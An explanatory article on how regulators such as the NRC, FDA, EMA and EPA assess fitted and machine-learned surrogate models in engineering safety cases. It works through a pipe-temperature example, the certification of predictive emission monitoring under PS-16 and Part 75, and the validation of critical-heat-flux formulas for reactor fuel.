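# How certification bodies treat machine-learned surrogate models in engineering safety cases

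## Surrogate models and what a certifier has to decide

A surrogate model is an approximation, fitted to data, that engineers use in place of a measurement, a physical test or a slower, more detailed model. Its *reference* is the thing it replaces, such as a gas analyser in a chimney or a simulation of air flowing over a wing. The surrogate's error is the difference between its output and the reference's. Engineers build surrogates, also called metamodels or emulators, when the reference is too slow or expensive to use as often as they would like. A high-resolution simulation can take hours, days or months, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A surrogate often reduces the computation needed by several orders of magnitude, according to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025).

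A surrogate trained on a simulation inherits the simulation's errors and adds its own. These errors hardly matter in a first sketch of a design, but they matter a good deal when the surrogate's output is used to decide how hard a reactor may run or whether a batch of medicine may leave the factory. In those settings the engineer usually has to convince a certification body, meaning an authority or accredited organisation whose approval a product, plant or method needs or relies on. Certification bodies accepted some surrogates decades ago, accept others only with conditions, and still refuse a few.

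### Twenty runs of a slow simulation

Suppose water cools a hot pipe, and an engineer wants to know how hot the pipe wall gets at different flow rates. One run of her simulation takes all night. She runs it twenty times, at flows of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 4.8 litres per second, and gets twenty wall temperatures, from 240 °C at the lowest flow down to 82 °C at the highest. (To keep the arithmetic checkable, let the simulation always return 40 plus 200 divided by the flow. The engineer does not know this.)

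She then fits a quadratic, choosing its three coefficients so that the squared differences from the twenty runs add up to as little as possible. The result is

T ≈ 320.4 − 113.4x + 13.66x²

where x is the flow and T the temperature. This is a surrogate, if a crude one. With a single input, as *Practical application of the multi-model approach in the study of complex systems* (2021) points out, building a surrogate is just curve fitting.

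The formula's training error, meaning its root-mean-square difference from the simulation on the twenty runs used to fit it, is about 7 °C. The largest error is at 1.0 litres per second, where the formula gives 221 °C and the simulation gives 240 °C. The formula is therefore least accurate where the pipe is hottest, and it underestimates the temperature there, which can't be seen from the average error alone.

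She could reduce the training error to zero by joining the twenty points with straight lines. But at 1.1 litres per second, where she never ran the simulation, the line would be a degree and a half too high. That error is small and in many uses harmless, but she can find it only by running the simulation at a flow she did not use for fitting. The error on unseen data matters more than the training error, because nearly every future use of the surrogate will be at a point she never ran.

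| Flow (litres per second) | Position relative to the runs | Simulation (°C) | Quadratic (°C) | Straight lines (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below all runs | 440 | 267 | 323 |
| 1.0 | on a run | 240 | 221 | 240 |
| 1.1 | between two runs | 222 | 212 | 223 |
| 2.9 | between two runs | 109 | 106 | 109 |
| 6.0 | above all runs | 73 | 132 | 71 |

Both surrogates interpolate between 1.0 and 4.8 litres per second and extrapolate outside that range. If a pump fails and the flow drops to 0.5 litres per second, the simulation gives 440 °C, but both surrogates predict temperatures more than 100 °C too low (top row of the table). Accurate predictions matter most in an accident like this. At 6.0 litres per second, the quadratic surrogate wrongly predicts that more cooling makes the pipe hotter. The training error does not reveal either failure.

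For this reason regulators ask which data went where. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put out for comment in 2019, want the data that measure a model's error kept apart from the data that set its coefficients. Where developers reuse the same data for both, the draft warns, the extra uncertainty can come to 2 or 3 percent even for a well-formed model, and reviewers may add a correction for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for the same separation in a draft guidance on AI models, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), and suggests taking the test data from a different clinical trial or different production batches. (The vocabulary is a nuisance. The NRC staff call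 the held-back data "validation data", FDA calls them "test data", and many machine-learning practitioners use "validation" for a tuning step that comes earlier.)

The quadratic is a regression formula, the oldest kind of surrogate, in which a person chooses the shape of the equation and the data determine its coefficients. A lookup table stores reference values at chosen points and interpolates between them, much as the straight lines do. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction it makes. A neural network chains together many simple functions, often with millions of adjustable weights, and can take in images or hundreds of sensor readings at once.

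A Gaussian process supplies an error bar with its predictions, which seems likely to make it the surrogate certifiers prefer. *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) explains that the error bar depends on an assumption about what sort of function the reference is, and is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

Fitted surrogate models were in use before engineers built them with machine learning. George Box and K. B. Wilson proposed fitting second-degree polynomials to designed experiments in 1951, and nuclear regulators have approved fitted formulas for reactor fuel for decades. There is no sharp line between those formulas and a neural network, since in both a procedure picks numbers that bring the output close to the data. But a reviewer can check less of a network by eye. They can plot the quadratic and see it turn upwards at high flow, but they can't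 plot a network with forty inputs, so the evidence about its behaviour has to come from tests.

### Safety cases, and who judges them

Engineers often present their argument to the certifier as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a similar definition, which its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), quotes from a defence standard. The NRC staff used the Ministry's definition in their own draft and noted in a footnote that this did not imply approval of British regulatory methods. Explicit safety cases date back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that they are now also used in rail, cars, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence.

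A safety case consists of claims, the arguments that connect them, and the evidence that supports them. Kaizer and colleagues illustrate this with a bridge. The top claim is that the bridge is safe to drive over. That is vague, so they split it into two smaller claims, that the bridge can bear the weight of the car and that no natural disaster will strike during the crossing. Each smaller claim then needs evidence, and they rank the possible evidence from weak to strong. Someone moving an oversized load should want much more evidence than a commuter crossing the same bridge, who will accept very little. Setting out the argument this way also makes omissions easy to see, such as the failure to consider other drivers.

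For the pipe, the top claim might be that the wall stays below 250 °C whenever the flow is between 1.0 and 4.8 litres per second. The argument would be that the surrogate's highest prediction in that range is 221 °C, which is still under the limit after adding 20 °C for error. The evidence would be the twenty runs, some fresh runs, and evidence that the simulation resembles a real pipe. A sceptical reader can challenge the surrogate or any other part of the case.

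A safety case can also be flawed, and a tidy argument does not guarantee that anyone looked for the hazard. The UK nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems in safety cases and another on the shortcomings found after the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

Several kinds of organization are involved in certification. Public regulators such as the NRC and FDA license nuclear plants and medicines under statute. Type-approval authorities, such as those in the car industry, examine a vehicle type once, and their approval covers every vehicle of that type the maker builds. Standards bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission mostly write the requirements that others apply. Private certifiers such as Germany's TÜV companies check products against these standards, and buyers rely on the certificates even where no law requires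 them.

In every case, an analyst builds the model, gathers the evidence and argues that people can trust it, and an assessor decides whether the evidence is enough. In regulated industries, the analyst and the assessor work for different organisations. The NRC draft calls the structured version of this review a credibility assessment, which determines whether a model can be trusted for one stated purpose. Although trust in a model is a matter of degree, the draft treats the outcome as yes or no because the decision it informs, such as whether to license a reactor core, is also yes or no.

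It is an open question whether one such framework could serve every industry. A subcommittee of ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, is trying to write one for machine-learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* lists the wide range of fields where these models are used as the first difficulty.

### Three roles for the same model

The same surrogate can face almost no scrutiny or a great deal, depending on its job.

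The least demanding use of a surrogate is exploring designs. An engineer tries ten thousand wing shapes on the surrogate, picks the best few and runs the trusted simulation or physical test on those. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends this approach, using a model that needs little compute for broad search and one that needs more for confirmation. If the surrogate is wrong, the company wastes time or misses a better wing, but the certifier has little reason for concern because the evidence in the safety case comes from the trusted method. FDA's draft guidance excludes AI used in drug discovery. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, made a similar argument when it objected that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) might rate design-only models as medium risk, where international guidance generally rates them low.

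A surrogate used for exploration is harmless only if the trusted method checks everything that matters. If the surrogate also picks the worst load cases, and engineers run the full simulation only on those, it becomes part of the evidence, because an error in it can leave the true worst case unchecked.

When a surrogate is used as evidence, its output supports a claim in the safety case. Drug makers already use models this way. EMA's *Points to consider for ICH Q8/Q9/Q10 guidelines* (2012) allows the certificate that accompanies a batch to report values calculated from models alongside test results. In FDA's scheme, how closely the assessor should examine the model depends on model influence, which is how much weight the model's output carries next to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be.

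The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants go home after a dose and which stay in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a camera system with a learned model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong fill is serious, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and its risk medium.

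In the vial example, the manufacturer got the lower rating by using an independent measurement, without changing the model. The developer of a surrogate that falls short can often do the same. FDA lists adding other types of evidence among the remedies for a model that has not been shown to be trustworthy enough.

The most demanding use of a surrogate is inside the product, where it takes in live data and its output affects control, for example by steering, opening a valve or shutting down a plant. The live data may include combinations of inputs that nobody thought to test. No analyst checks the output before it takes effect, so the control loop acts on nonsense that a reviewer might have noticed offline.

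The three overlap somewhat. A model that predicts a tablet's quality may first serve as evidence for releasing a batch and later be used to adjust the machine that presses the tablets. EMA's *Preliminary QIG considerations regarding pharmaceutical process models* therefore ties the justification a company must supply primarily to the model's purpose and its role in control and decision-making, and secondarily to the type of algorithm.

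### Five questions

Whatever the industry, the assessor of a surrogate ends up asking much the same things.

1. What is the reference, and how good is it?
2. Where is the surrogate valid?
3. What margin covers its error?
4. What detects misuse?
5. What happens after a change?

The accuracy of the reference is easy to overlook. If the pipe simulation is 30 °C out, a surrogate that copies it perfectly is also 30 °C out. FDA asks developers to describe the reference method behind their test data and summarise how well it performs. The NRC staff add that the error that matters is the model's error in actual use. In an experiment, engineers know where on a fuel assembly the trouble started and could check the model's prediction at that spot. Nobody has that information in a safety analysis, so the draft tells reviewers not to use it when they compute the error.

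The domain of validity is the set of inputs and conditions for which evidence establishes the surrogate's error. For the pipe, it is flows from 1.0 to 4.8 litres per second, with that pipe and that coolant. The domain is harder to define when there are several inputs. Engineers usually set a separate minimum and maximum for each input, because software can easily check whether a point lies inside the resulting box. But the data seldom fill the box. If all the low-pressure tests used low flow and all the high-pressure tests used high flow, then low pressure with high flow is inside the box but far from any data. Kaizer and colleagues distinguish between well-covered regions, holes surrounded by data, thinly covered edges, and isolated corners, where a model might return an absurd result such as a negative power. They quote an engineer who described the domain's true shape as a "hyper-jelly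 bean". A small hole is usually tolerable, but an isolated corner is tolerable only if a separate argument shows that the model errs on the safe side there.

A margin is an allowance for the surrogate's error and uncertainty, applied in whichever direction is safe for the quantity being predicted. The engineer adds degrees to the prediction for the pipe, but would subtract from a prediction of a beam's strength. Sizing the margin is difficult because errors in use may be larger than any she has seen in her runs. If she makes 20 fresh runs at random across the conditions of use, the probability that the largest error among them covers at least 95 percent of all cases is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. To be 95 percent confident, she needs 59 runs. A bound that covers at least 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence is called a 95/95 limit. It is unreliable if the runs do not resemble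 future use, however many she makes.

The main misuse of a surrogate is using it outside its domain. The simplest defence is a range check that rejects inputs outside the box, though it still accepts inputs in a hole or an empty corner inside it. When the surrogate is part of a product, engineers may add a runtime monitor, a separate function that detects when the learned component is outside its domain or wrong and triggers a fallback. A monitor helps only if it catches the problem in time and the fallback is safe.

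Last, a certifier has to decide how to handle changes after approval. Certifiers mostly approve frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed unless somebody approves them again. FDA notes that some AI models can adapt without human intervention. For models in drug manufacturing, it wants ongoing monitoring and may want a model retrained and retested after a change, depending on how much the change affects performance. Even when a model's parameters are frozen, the conditions in which it is used can change. New raw materials arrive, sensors age, and limescale narrows the pipe while the formula for its temperature stays the same. The software that supplies a model's inputs can also change. Many reactor-fuel formulas take their inputs from a separate computer code that calculates the local flow of coolant. The NRC draft calls for a complete revalidation if an analyst moves such a formula to a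 different code or substantially changes the options in the old one, even if the formula's coefficients stay the same.

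## Predicting smokestack emissions instead of measuring them

Plants that burn fuel often have to report how much pollution leaves their smokestacks. They usually measure it with what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS), which draws gas from the stack into analysers around the clock. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) instead uses a fitted formula or neural network to estimate the concentration of a gas, most often nitrogen oxides (NOx), from readings the plant already collects, such as fuel flow, exhaust temperature and power output. EPA's *Performance Specifications and Other Monitoring Information* defines the two systems in almost the same words, and the main difference is where the input data come from.

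A surrogate's predicted emissions are checked against direct measurements of the gas, which anyone with an analyser and access to the stack can repeat. This makes emissions about the easiest case for accepting a surrogate.

Plants want the surrogate because it costs less than analysers. *Development of Predictive Emissions Monitoring System Using Open Source Machine Learning Library* (Si, Tarnoczi and colleagues, 2019) puts its purchase cost at about half that of analysers and its running cost at 10 to 20 percent of theirs. In Control Global's *Virtual Instrumentation Monitors Arkansas Emissions*, an employee of a power cooperative says the cooperative asked for a proposal for a software replacement because its analysers were obsolete and new ones would have been very expensive.

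### From a state permit to a federal rule

Predicting emissions predates the use of neural networks. According to Si and colleagues, engineers built a polynomial in 1973 that predicted NOx from three gas turbines, and a later computer version ran alongside certified analysers for more than ten years. The first system to receive a regulator's approval was installed in 1993 on a gas-fired boiler at Arkansas Eastman, a chemical plant near Batesville, and used 22 process readings.

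No regulator had written rules for predicting emissions instead of measuring them. *Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (Reinermann and Keeler, 1995) reports that the Arkansas pollution agency put the requirements into the plant's permit and modelled them on Performance Specification 2, EPA's test for hardware analysers. It also reports that Texas modelled its rules on a stricter federal regulation for power plants, 40 CFR Part 75 Subpart E.

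Keeler had a commercial interest as chief technical officer of Pavilion, which sold a PEMS called Software CEM. Neural networks were already in commercial use for predicting emissions in the mid-1990s. *Predictive Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) for a Paper Mill Power Boiler* (1997) describes one that started work at a Texas mill in October 1995 and had passed three recertifications by the time of the paper.

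Nobody publishes a full count of the systems in use. Chemical Online reports about 100 Pavilion installations since 1993, and Pollution Online (2003) reports more than 200. Another vendor, CMC Solutions, told Si and colleagues that plants in the United States had installed over 300 systems under the main federal air rules, some of them only as backups. These figures come from vendors and give only a rough idea of the scale.

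Through the 1990s and most of the 2000s, EPA judged applications one at a time, using a draft specification on its website as a guide. The agency later conceded that it had taken the draft mostly from the analyser rules and had done no extensive research for it. It proposed a rule in August 2005 and issued the final version in March 2009 as *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (PS-16). PS-16 sets the tests for plants that want to use a PEMS in place of analysers and have whatever approval they need, but it doesn't require any plant to use one.

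During the rulemaking, EPA proposed that a PEMS come within 10 percent of the reference method. Several commenters objected that analysers used for the same purpose only had to come within 20 percent. EPA replied that the 20 percent limit dated from the 1970s and reflected the instruments of that time, and that test results showed the great majority of installed PEMS could repeatedly meet 10 percent. It kept the 10 percent limit for concentrations above 100 parts per million (ppm), so in that range a surrogate must meet a tighter limit than the analyser it replaces. EPA relaxed the limit at lower concentrations, where the reference method's own error can use up much of a 10 percent allowance, so an accurate model could fail.

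The description below follows the wording of EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023). That wording was still in force in August 2026, according to *Appendix B to Part 60—Performance Specifications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

### Inputs, envelopes and sensors

A PEMS normally needs at least three inputs, and a plant needs permission from EPA's Administrator to use fewer. The plant declares a minimum and a maximum for each input. PS-16 calls these ranges the operating envelope. The plant must support the envelope with data from the model's development, vendor information or engineering calculations. If it can't, the envelope is limited to the ranges the inputs covered during the certification test.

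A prediction made from an input outside its envelope cannot be used as evidence of compliance, even if every instrument is working. PS-16 classes a sensor that reads outside the envelope as defective, while noting that it "may be functioning properly". The system must also include a plan for detecting such readings and alerting the operator.

The envelope is the box of separate ranges described in the last section, and it can have the same holes and empty corners because PS-16 sets no limit on combinations of inputs. Other restrictions help a little. The plant may burn only fuels that the training or the tests covered, and it has to explain how weather and seasons affect the predictions. The plant can't control the humidity during a test, so EPA lets it work out the effect of humidity and extrapolate to the conditions it expects. This is surprising, since the rule otherwise excludes everything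 beyond the tested range.

An envelope also can't detect a sensor that drifts while staying within its range. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees low may look normal and still make every prediction wrong. The plant therefore has to check each input at least daily, for instance by comparing duplicate sensors or by using a second model that predicts each reading from the others. Some products also fill in an estimate when a sensor fails. Chemical Online presents this as a selling point, since the predictions stay accurate while an instrument is broken. But one surrogate's output then becomes another's input, and EPA requires approval before a plant uses these estimates.

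### The certification test

The developer has to finish training the model before certification begins. A test team then compares the PEMS's predictions with measurements of the stack gas taken at the same time using an official reference method. This keeps the test data separate from the training data, as nuclear and drug regulators also ask.

The number of comparison runs depends on how the plant will use the predictions. If they are used only to flag periods of excess emissions, nine runs are enough, three each at low, middle and high load. If they are used to show continual compliance with a limit, the plant needs 27 runs, nine at each load. A run usually lasts at least 21 minutes, with seven minutes at each of three points across the stack, so the 27-run test takes about nine and a half hours of sampling.

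The team may do more than nine runs at a load and discard up to three, although the discarded data still have to go into the report. This seems generous, because a team that does twelve runs and drops the worst three has shown only that the model is accurate in three-quarters of the runs.

Suppose a boiler has a NOx limit of 80 ppm, and nine runs at middle load give an average of 50 ppm by the reference method and 48 ppm by the model. Subtracting each prediction from its measurement gives these differences, in ppm:

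6, −2, 2, 4, 0, 2, −2, 6, 2

Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 3. Nine runs are a small sample, so the rule adds an allowance for chance, the confidence coefficient. This is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, times a factor from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs):

cc = 2.306 × 3 / √9 = 2.306 ppm

The result that decides the test is the relative accuracy. The name is misleading, since it is a measure of error and a smaller number is better:

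RA = (mean difference + cc) / reference mean = (2 + 2.306) / 50 ≈ 8.6 percent

The limit is 10 percent for predictions above 100 ppm and 20 percent between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm the mean difference may not exceed 2 ppm. The boiler passes easily. (If its legal limit had been 120 ppm, the average of 50 would have been less than half of it. The rule then divides by the legal limit instead of the measured average, and the same errors give 3.6 percent.)

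The relative accuracy of 8.6 percent covers the average error, unlike the 95/95 limit that nuclear regulators use for reactor fuel. Individual predictions can be further off, and two of the nine runs were off by 6 ppm, or about 12 percent.

### When the model reads low

A PEMS used to show continual compliance undergoes three more tests. The bias test takes the middle-load runs and compares the mean difference between the PEMS and the reference method with the confidence coefficient. In the example, the mean difference of 2 ppm is less than the confidence coefficient of 2.306 ppm, so the shortfall could be due to chance, and the plant may go on reporting 48 ppm when the reference method gives 50 ppm.

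Now suppose the model is steadier, and the differences are 4, 0, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0, 4 and 2. The mean is still 2 ppm, but the standard deviation is only 1.5, so the confidence coefficient falls to 1.153 and the relative accuracy improves to 6.3 percent. The mean difference is now larger than the confidence coefficient, and the plant has to multiply all future predictions by a bias factor:

B = 1 + mean difference / mean prediction = 1 + 2/48 ≈ 1.042

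This turns an average prediction of 48 ppm into 50.

It's odd that the better model gets the correction, but the statistics are sound, because with less scatter the 2 ppm is clearly a real error. However, with nine runs around 50 ppm, a model could read almost 5 ppm low and still pass the accuracy and bias tests without correction if its errors varied enough from run to run.

The bias factor in PS-16 can only raise reported emissions. PS-16 defines the difference only as the one "between each RM and PEMS run", where RM is the reference method, and doesn't give the order of subtraction. The formula makes sense only if the prediction is subtracted from the measurement, since the other order would lower predictions that were already too low. The test also uses the signed mean difference. If a model predicts 2 ppm too high, its mean difference is −2, which can never exceed the test's positive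 threshold, so the plant keeps over-reporting its emissions. The bias factor is the nearest thing in PS-16 to a margin, but it removes only the average error found in the test, and the plant adds nothing for the remaining scatter.

The F-test checks whether the predictions vary more than the measurements by dividing the variance of the predictions by that of the measurements. With nine runs, the ratio may not exceed about 3.4. At steady load the measured emissions may hardly vary, which would make the ratio very large, so the rule sets a minimum for the measured variation.

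The correlation test is meant to catch a model whose predictions hardly change, since such a model would pass the F-test comfortably. The test pools the runs from all three loads and requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between predictions and measurements, so a straight line through the paired points must account for at least 64 percent of the variation. EPA waives this test for plants whose emissions can't be varied enough to show a pattern. The waiver ends if a later yearly test finds that the measured values vary by more than 30 percent.

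### Measuring again after approval

Some commenters wanted EPA to drop regular audits, and one argued that a PEMS is inherently reliable. That argument has some merit because software doesn't wear out, but the boiler and the sensors do. EPA kept the audits, answering that no commenter had supplied data to show lasting accuracy and that a model's performance depends on things that change over time.

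The plant repeats the accuracy test once a year, with at least nine runs at normal load. In each of the other three quarters it does a smaller audit of at least three half-hour measurements, for which it may use a cheaper portable analyser. If the model passes every audit in its first year and then the next yearly test, the plant can replace the quarterly audits with one mid-year audit until the model fails an audit or a yearly test.

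A plant must certify its model again from the start if the model fails an audit or if a change could significantly alter emissions. EPA's examples of such changes include turbine ageing, process modifications, new operating modes and changes to pollution controls. If a plant certified its model at 80 to 100 percent of a unit's range and now wants to run at 50 percent, it has to test again over the wider range. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first.

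Turbine ageing is an odd item on that list because it happens gradually, so in practice audits probably have to detect it. A new pollution control is easier to act on because its installation has a known date.

EPA's 2009 text called for a new accuracy test after any sensor was replaced. The 2023 text calls for one only if the sensor supplies a critical input and the replacement either gives a different output or scaling or changes the model's historical training data.

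The operator may also retrain the model after a yearly test, if the retrained model passes the F-test and the correlation test. This rule suits a model that stays fixed for months at a time much better than one that is constantly updated. Si and colleagues describe an experiment on a gas turbine in which the best interval for retraining a neural network was ten days. Each retraining needs fresh measurements from the stack, so a plant on that schedule would still need its analysers.

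### Why the model can stay closed

PS-16 treats a polynomial and a neural network alike, because none of its pass marks depends on what is inside the model. The developer of a physics-based model does have to state the physical assumptions, and the developer of a regression has to make the training data available. Si and colleagues built a network with four hidden layers and eight inputs for a gas turbine and steam generator at a Canadian oil facility. On 3,020 hours of test data, its correlation with the analysers was 0.945, and the average prediction differed from the average measurement by 0.14 percent. An inspector applying PS-16 would want this kind of comparison from the stack itself.

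EPA can maintain this indifference because an inspector who doubts the model can still have the emissions measured directly with a probe in the stack. The rule also requires separate approval for each installation, which matters because a model that works on one unit may not work on a similar one. A team in Taiwan fitted a statistical model to a generating unit at one power station and then tried it on a unit of the same size and type at another. The model didn't work there because the two units differed in condition, operation and maintenance. A day of measurements at the second stack could reveal that problem, which studying the formula would not have shown.

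Measurement has limits too. The yearly test and three quarterly audits can total less than eight hours of sampling a year, and the operator has some choice of the day. The rest of the time, the regulator relies on the envelope and the sensor checks. This is a particular problem during start-up and shutdown, when models perform poorly, according to Si and colleagues. The certification test begins at the lowest safe, stable load, so it may include no start-ups.

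Finding a model's errors months late is tolerable for emissions because those errors don't cause accidents. If the model reads low for three months, the plant may break its legal limit without anyone noticing, and people downwind breathe somewhat dirtier air than reported. That is a real harm, but an audit in the next quarter can still limit it. A model whose first serious error could cause an accident would need a different kind of evidence.

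### A month of measurements for power plants

EPA sets much stricter requirements where emissions have a price. Under the acid rain programme, power plants hold tradable allowances for their pollution, so a monitor that reads low saves its owner money. eCFR's *Subpart E—Alternative Monitoring Systems*, part of the programme's monitoring rules in Part 75, sets out how a plant can get approval for an alternative to the standard analysers. The plant must show that the alternative is at least as good in precision, reliability, accessibility and timeliness.

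| | PS-16, flagging excess emissions | PS-16, continual compliance | Part 75 Subpart E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum comparison data | 9 runs | 27 runs | hourly pairs for 90 percent of 720 operating hours |
| Approximate sampling time | 3 hours | 9.5 hours | 648 hours |
| Bias test, F-test and correlation of at least 0.8 | no | yes | yes |
| Required availability | none stated | none stated | valid data for 95 percent of operating hours over a year |

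Si and colleagues call the requirements of the two rules consistent, which is fair for the statistical tests, but Subpart E requires nearly 70 times as much sampling as the larger PS-16 test. The plant has to run a certified analyser or a reference method alongside the model for a month of operation, so it must own or hire the equipment the model is meant to replace. It also needs at least 24 consecutive hours of paired data for each alternative fuel with a significantly different sulphur content. If the model passes on some fuels and fails on others, the plant may collect data for up to 1,440 more hours and try again.

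Commenters on PS-16 suggested longer sampling of this kind for ordinary plants too. EPA refused, saying it would make PEMS "economically impractical" at those plants.

Few power plants have taken the Part 75 route. Si and colleagues count 26 generating units approved between 2001 and 2018, 22 of them gas turbines. EPA's *Part 75 Petition Responses* (2025), which runs to July 2025, lists the most recent first-time approval of a PEMS in November 2012, for seven units at the Harry L. Oswald station. The later PEMS entries are all changes to existing approvals, the latest in May 2025 for eight units at the T.H. Wharton station. The month of parallel measurement may have deterred others. Most power plants may also have already had analysers and seen little reason to replace them.

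## Predicting when reactor fuel overheats

To predict when reactor fuel will overheat, engineers use a formula for how much heat the fuel can give off before the water stops cooling it properly. Measuring that limit in a working reactor would require overheating the fuel, so they measure it in a laboratory, on electrically heated copies of the fuel, and fit the formula to the results. American regulators have accepted such formulas for about half a century, even though an error in one could lead to damaged fuel.

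### How boiling stops cooling the fuel

The fuel in a water-cooled reactor is a stack of pellets inside a thin metal tube, the cladding, with water flowing past it. At first, boiling at the surface of the cladding improves cooling. Bubbles break away and cooler water takes their place, and this stirring carries off a lot of heat while the metal stays fairly cool. But if the heat flux (the heat leaving each square metre of cladding per second) gets too high, vapour covers the surface and keeps liquid from reaching it. Vapour is a poor coolant, and the pellets go on giving off heat at much the same rate, so the cladding gets hotter until the heat can escape some other way. By then the cladding may have weakened or melted. The heat flux at which this starts is called the critical heat flux.

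That describes a pressurised-water reactor, where the coolant stays mostly liquid. In the upper part of a boiling-water reactor, most of the flow is steam, and a thin film of water on the cladding cools it. If the film dries out, the cladding temperature rises, usually less sharply than in a pressurised-water reactor, but a rod that stays dry for long will also fail.

No complete theory predicts either event. Kaizer and colleagues write that in a pressurised-water reactor, bubbles probably crowd together and keep liquid off the metal, but that nobody fully understands the ultimate cause. The process depends strongly on turbulence and involves several length scales at once. Developers therefore use physics to choose the form of a formula and fit its coefficients to experimental data.

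Federal regulations require limits that keep the fuel from failing, both in normal operation and in foreseeable upsets such as a loss of coolant flow. For a pressurised-water reactor, the NRC's review plan specifies a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod stays below its critical heat flux. For a boiling-water reactor, at least 99.9 percent of the rods must avoid drying out. Both limits are somewhat cautious, since a rod may survive briefly exceeding its critical heat flux or drying out.

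To apply a formula in a pressurised-water reactor, an analyst first runs a computer code that works out the flow around the rods. Take a small bundle of 25 rods, 3.65 metres tall. The code divides the water into 36 channels and each channel into 48 slices, which makes 1,728 places. At each one the analyst computes the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

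The lowest ratio anywhere in the core must stay above a set limit. That limit has to be higher than 1 because the formula is imperfect; with a perfect formula, any ratio above 1 would be safe. Most of the work in approving a formula goes into deciding how much higher the limit should be.

### Thirty-four claims and their evidence

The NRC has reviewed these formulas since it began work in 1975. In their 2019 draft, Kaizer and colleagues turned that experience into a generic safety case that a reviewer can reuse for any formula of this kind. The draft records past practice and is not a regulation. The NRC's website still lists it as a draft for comment, on a page last reviewed in March 2021.

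The top claim, that the model can be trusted, rests on three others: that the experimental data are appropriate, that the developer generated the model in a logical way, and that the validation is sufficient. The staff split these further into 34 claims that evidence can support directly. For each, they rank the possible evidence from weak to strong and note the level reviewers have usually accepted, often not the strongest. For example, the strongest evidence that a formula contains all the necessary inputs would be a demonstration from first principles, but the staff know of nobody who can supply one.

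The data come from a handful of laboratories. Technicians hold the pressure, flow and inlet temperature steady and raise the power slowly until the temperature measured inside one of the rods jumps, typically by 11 to 28 °C in under a second. Then they cut the power and record the conditions. The threshold for what counts as a jump is partly arbitrary, and a slightly different one might pick out a different rod. The technicians also repeat some tests during the campaign to see how much the results vary under the same conditions.

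A fuel assembly for a pressurised-water reactor may have 17 rows of 17 rods, but heating all of them would take too much power, so laboratories test smaller copies with five rows of five or six rows of six. Early tests used four rows of four, but the cold outer wall affected the rods in the middle. The test rig also can't withstand sudden changes of pressure, so the developer has to argue from other tests for upsets that involve them.

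The spacer grid, a metal lattice that holds the fuel rods apart and stirs the water, is probably the part of the fuel that matters most. The codes don't simulate its effect on the critical heat flux, so the formula's coefficients have to account for it. A formula fitted with one grid may therefore be wrong for another. Kaizer and colleagues list about forty industry reports on these formulas from 1970 to 2016, and several are addenda that extend an existing formula to a new grid. When a design changes, the developer generally has to run new tests and go back to the regulator.

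### Why a guess could be acceptable

The staff care much less about where a formula came from. They write that a developer could arguably guess both its form and its coefficients, and "there would be no reason to disallow" the result if it had proper validation, behaved reasonably over its range of use and had a known uncertainty.

The nuclear regulator's reviewers treat every formula as purely data-driven, even one derived from the equations of physics, and allow its use only where tests have checked it. Lacking such a derivation therefore doesn't count against a formula.

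In practice, reviewers ask for more than a good score. They ask why the developer chose the formula's shape, mostly because knowing this makes the review quicker, and they check that its curves are smooth and move in the expected direction. Developers often accept a slightly larger error to get sensible trends.

Held-back data are independent only as long as nobody uses them to choose between candidate models. Passing the test is good evidence for a model if it was the only candidate, but much weaker evidence if the developer tested a thousand and submitted the one that did best, because its score may be partly luck. This problem matters more for machine learning than for older formulas.

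### The box and the smaller region inside it

If the case for a model depends almost entirely on validation, it matters a great deal where the validation data lie. Kaizer and colleagues distinguish two domains. The application domain is the box of minimum and maximum values described in the first section, one pair for each input. The expected domain is the set of conditions the plant will reach in normal operation and in foreseeable upsets. It is a smaller region inside the box, with a shape so irregular that developers generally don't define it mathematically.

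The staff divide the space of inputs into six kinds of region:

| Region | Where the data are | Whether the formula may be used |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | inside it and all around it | yes |
| Localised hole | around it, with few or none inside | generally yes, if the hole is small |
| Edge | on some sides only | near the data; further out only with another justification |
| Isolated, behaviour known | far away | yes, if a separate argument shows that the formula errs on the safe side |
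| Isolated, behaviour unknown | far away | no, although the box includes it |
| Outside the box | not applicable | no, and the code can detect it |

Zero flow is an example of an isolated region with known behaviour. Developers commonly build a formula so that the critical heat flux falls to zero when the flow does. Still water can carry off a good deal of heat by boiling, so the formula greatly underestimates the critical heat flux there, which is an error on the safe side.

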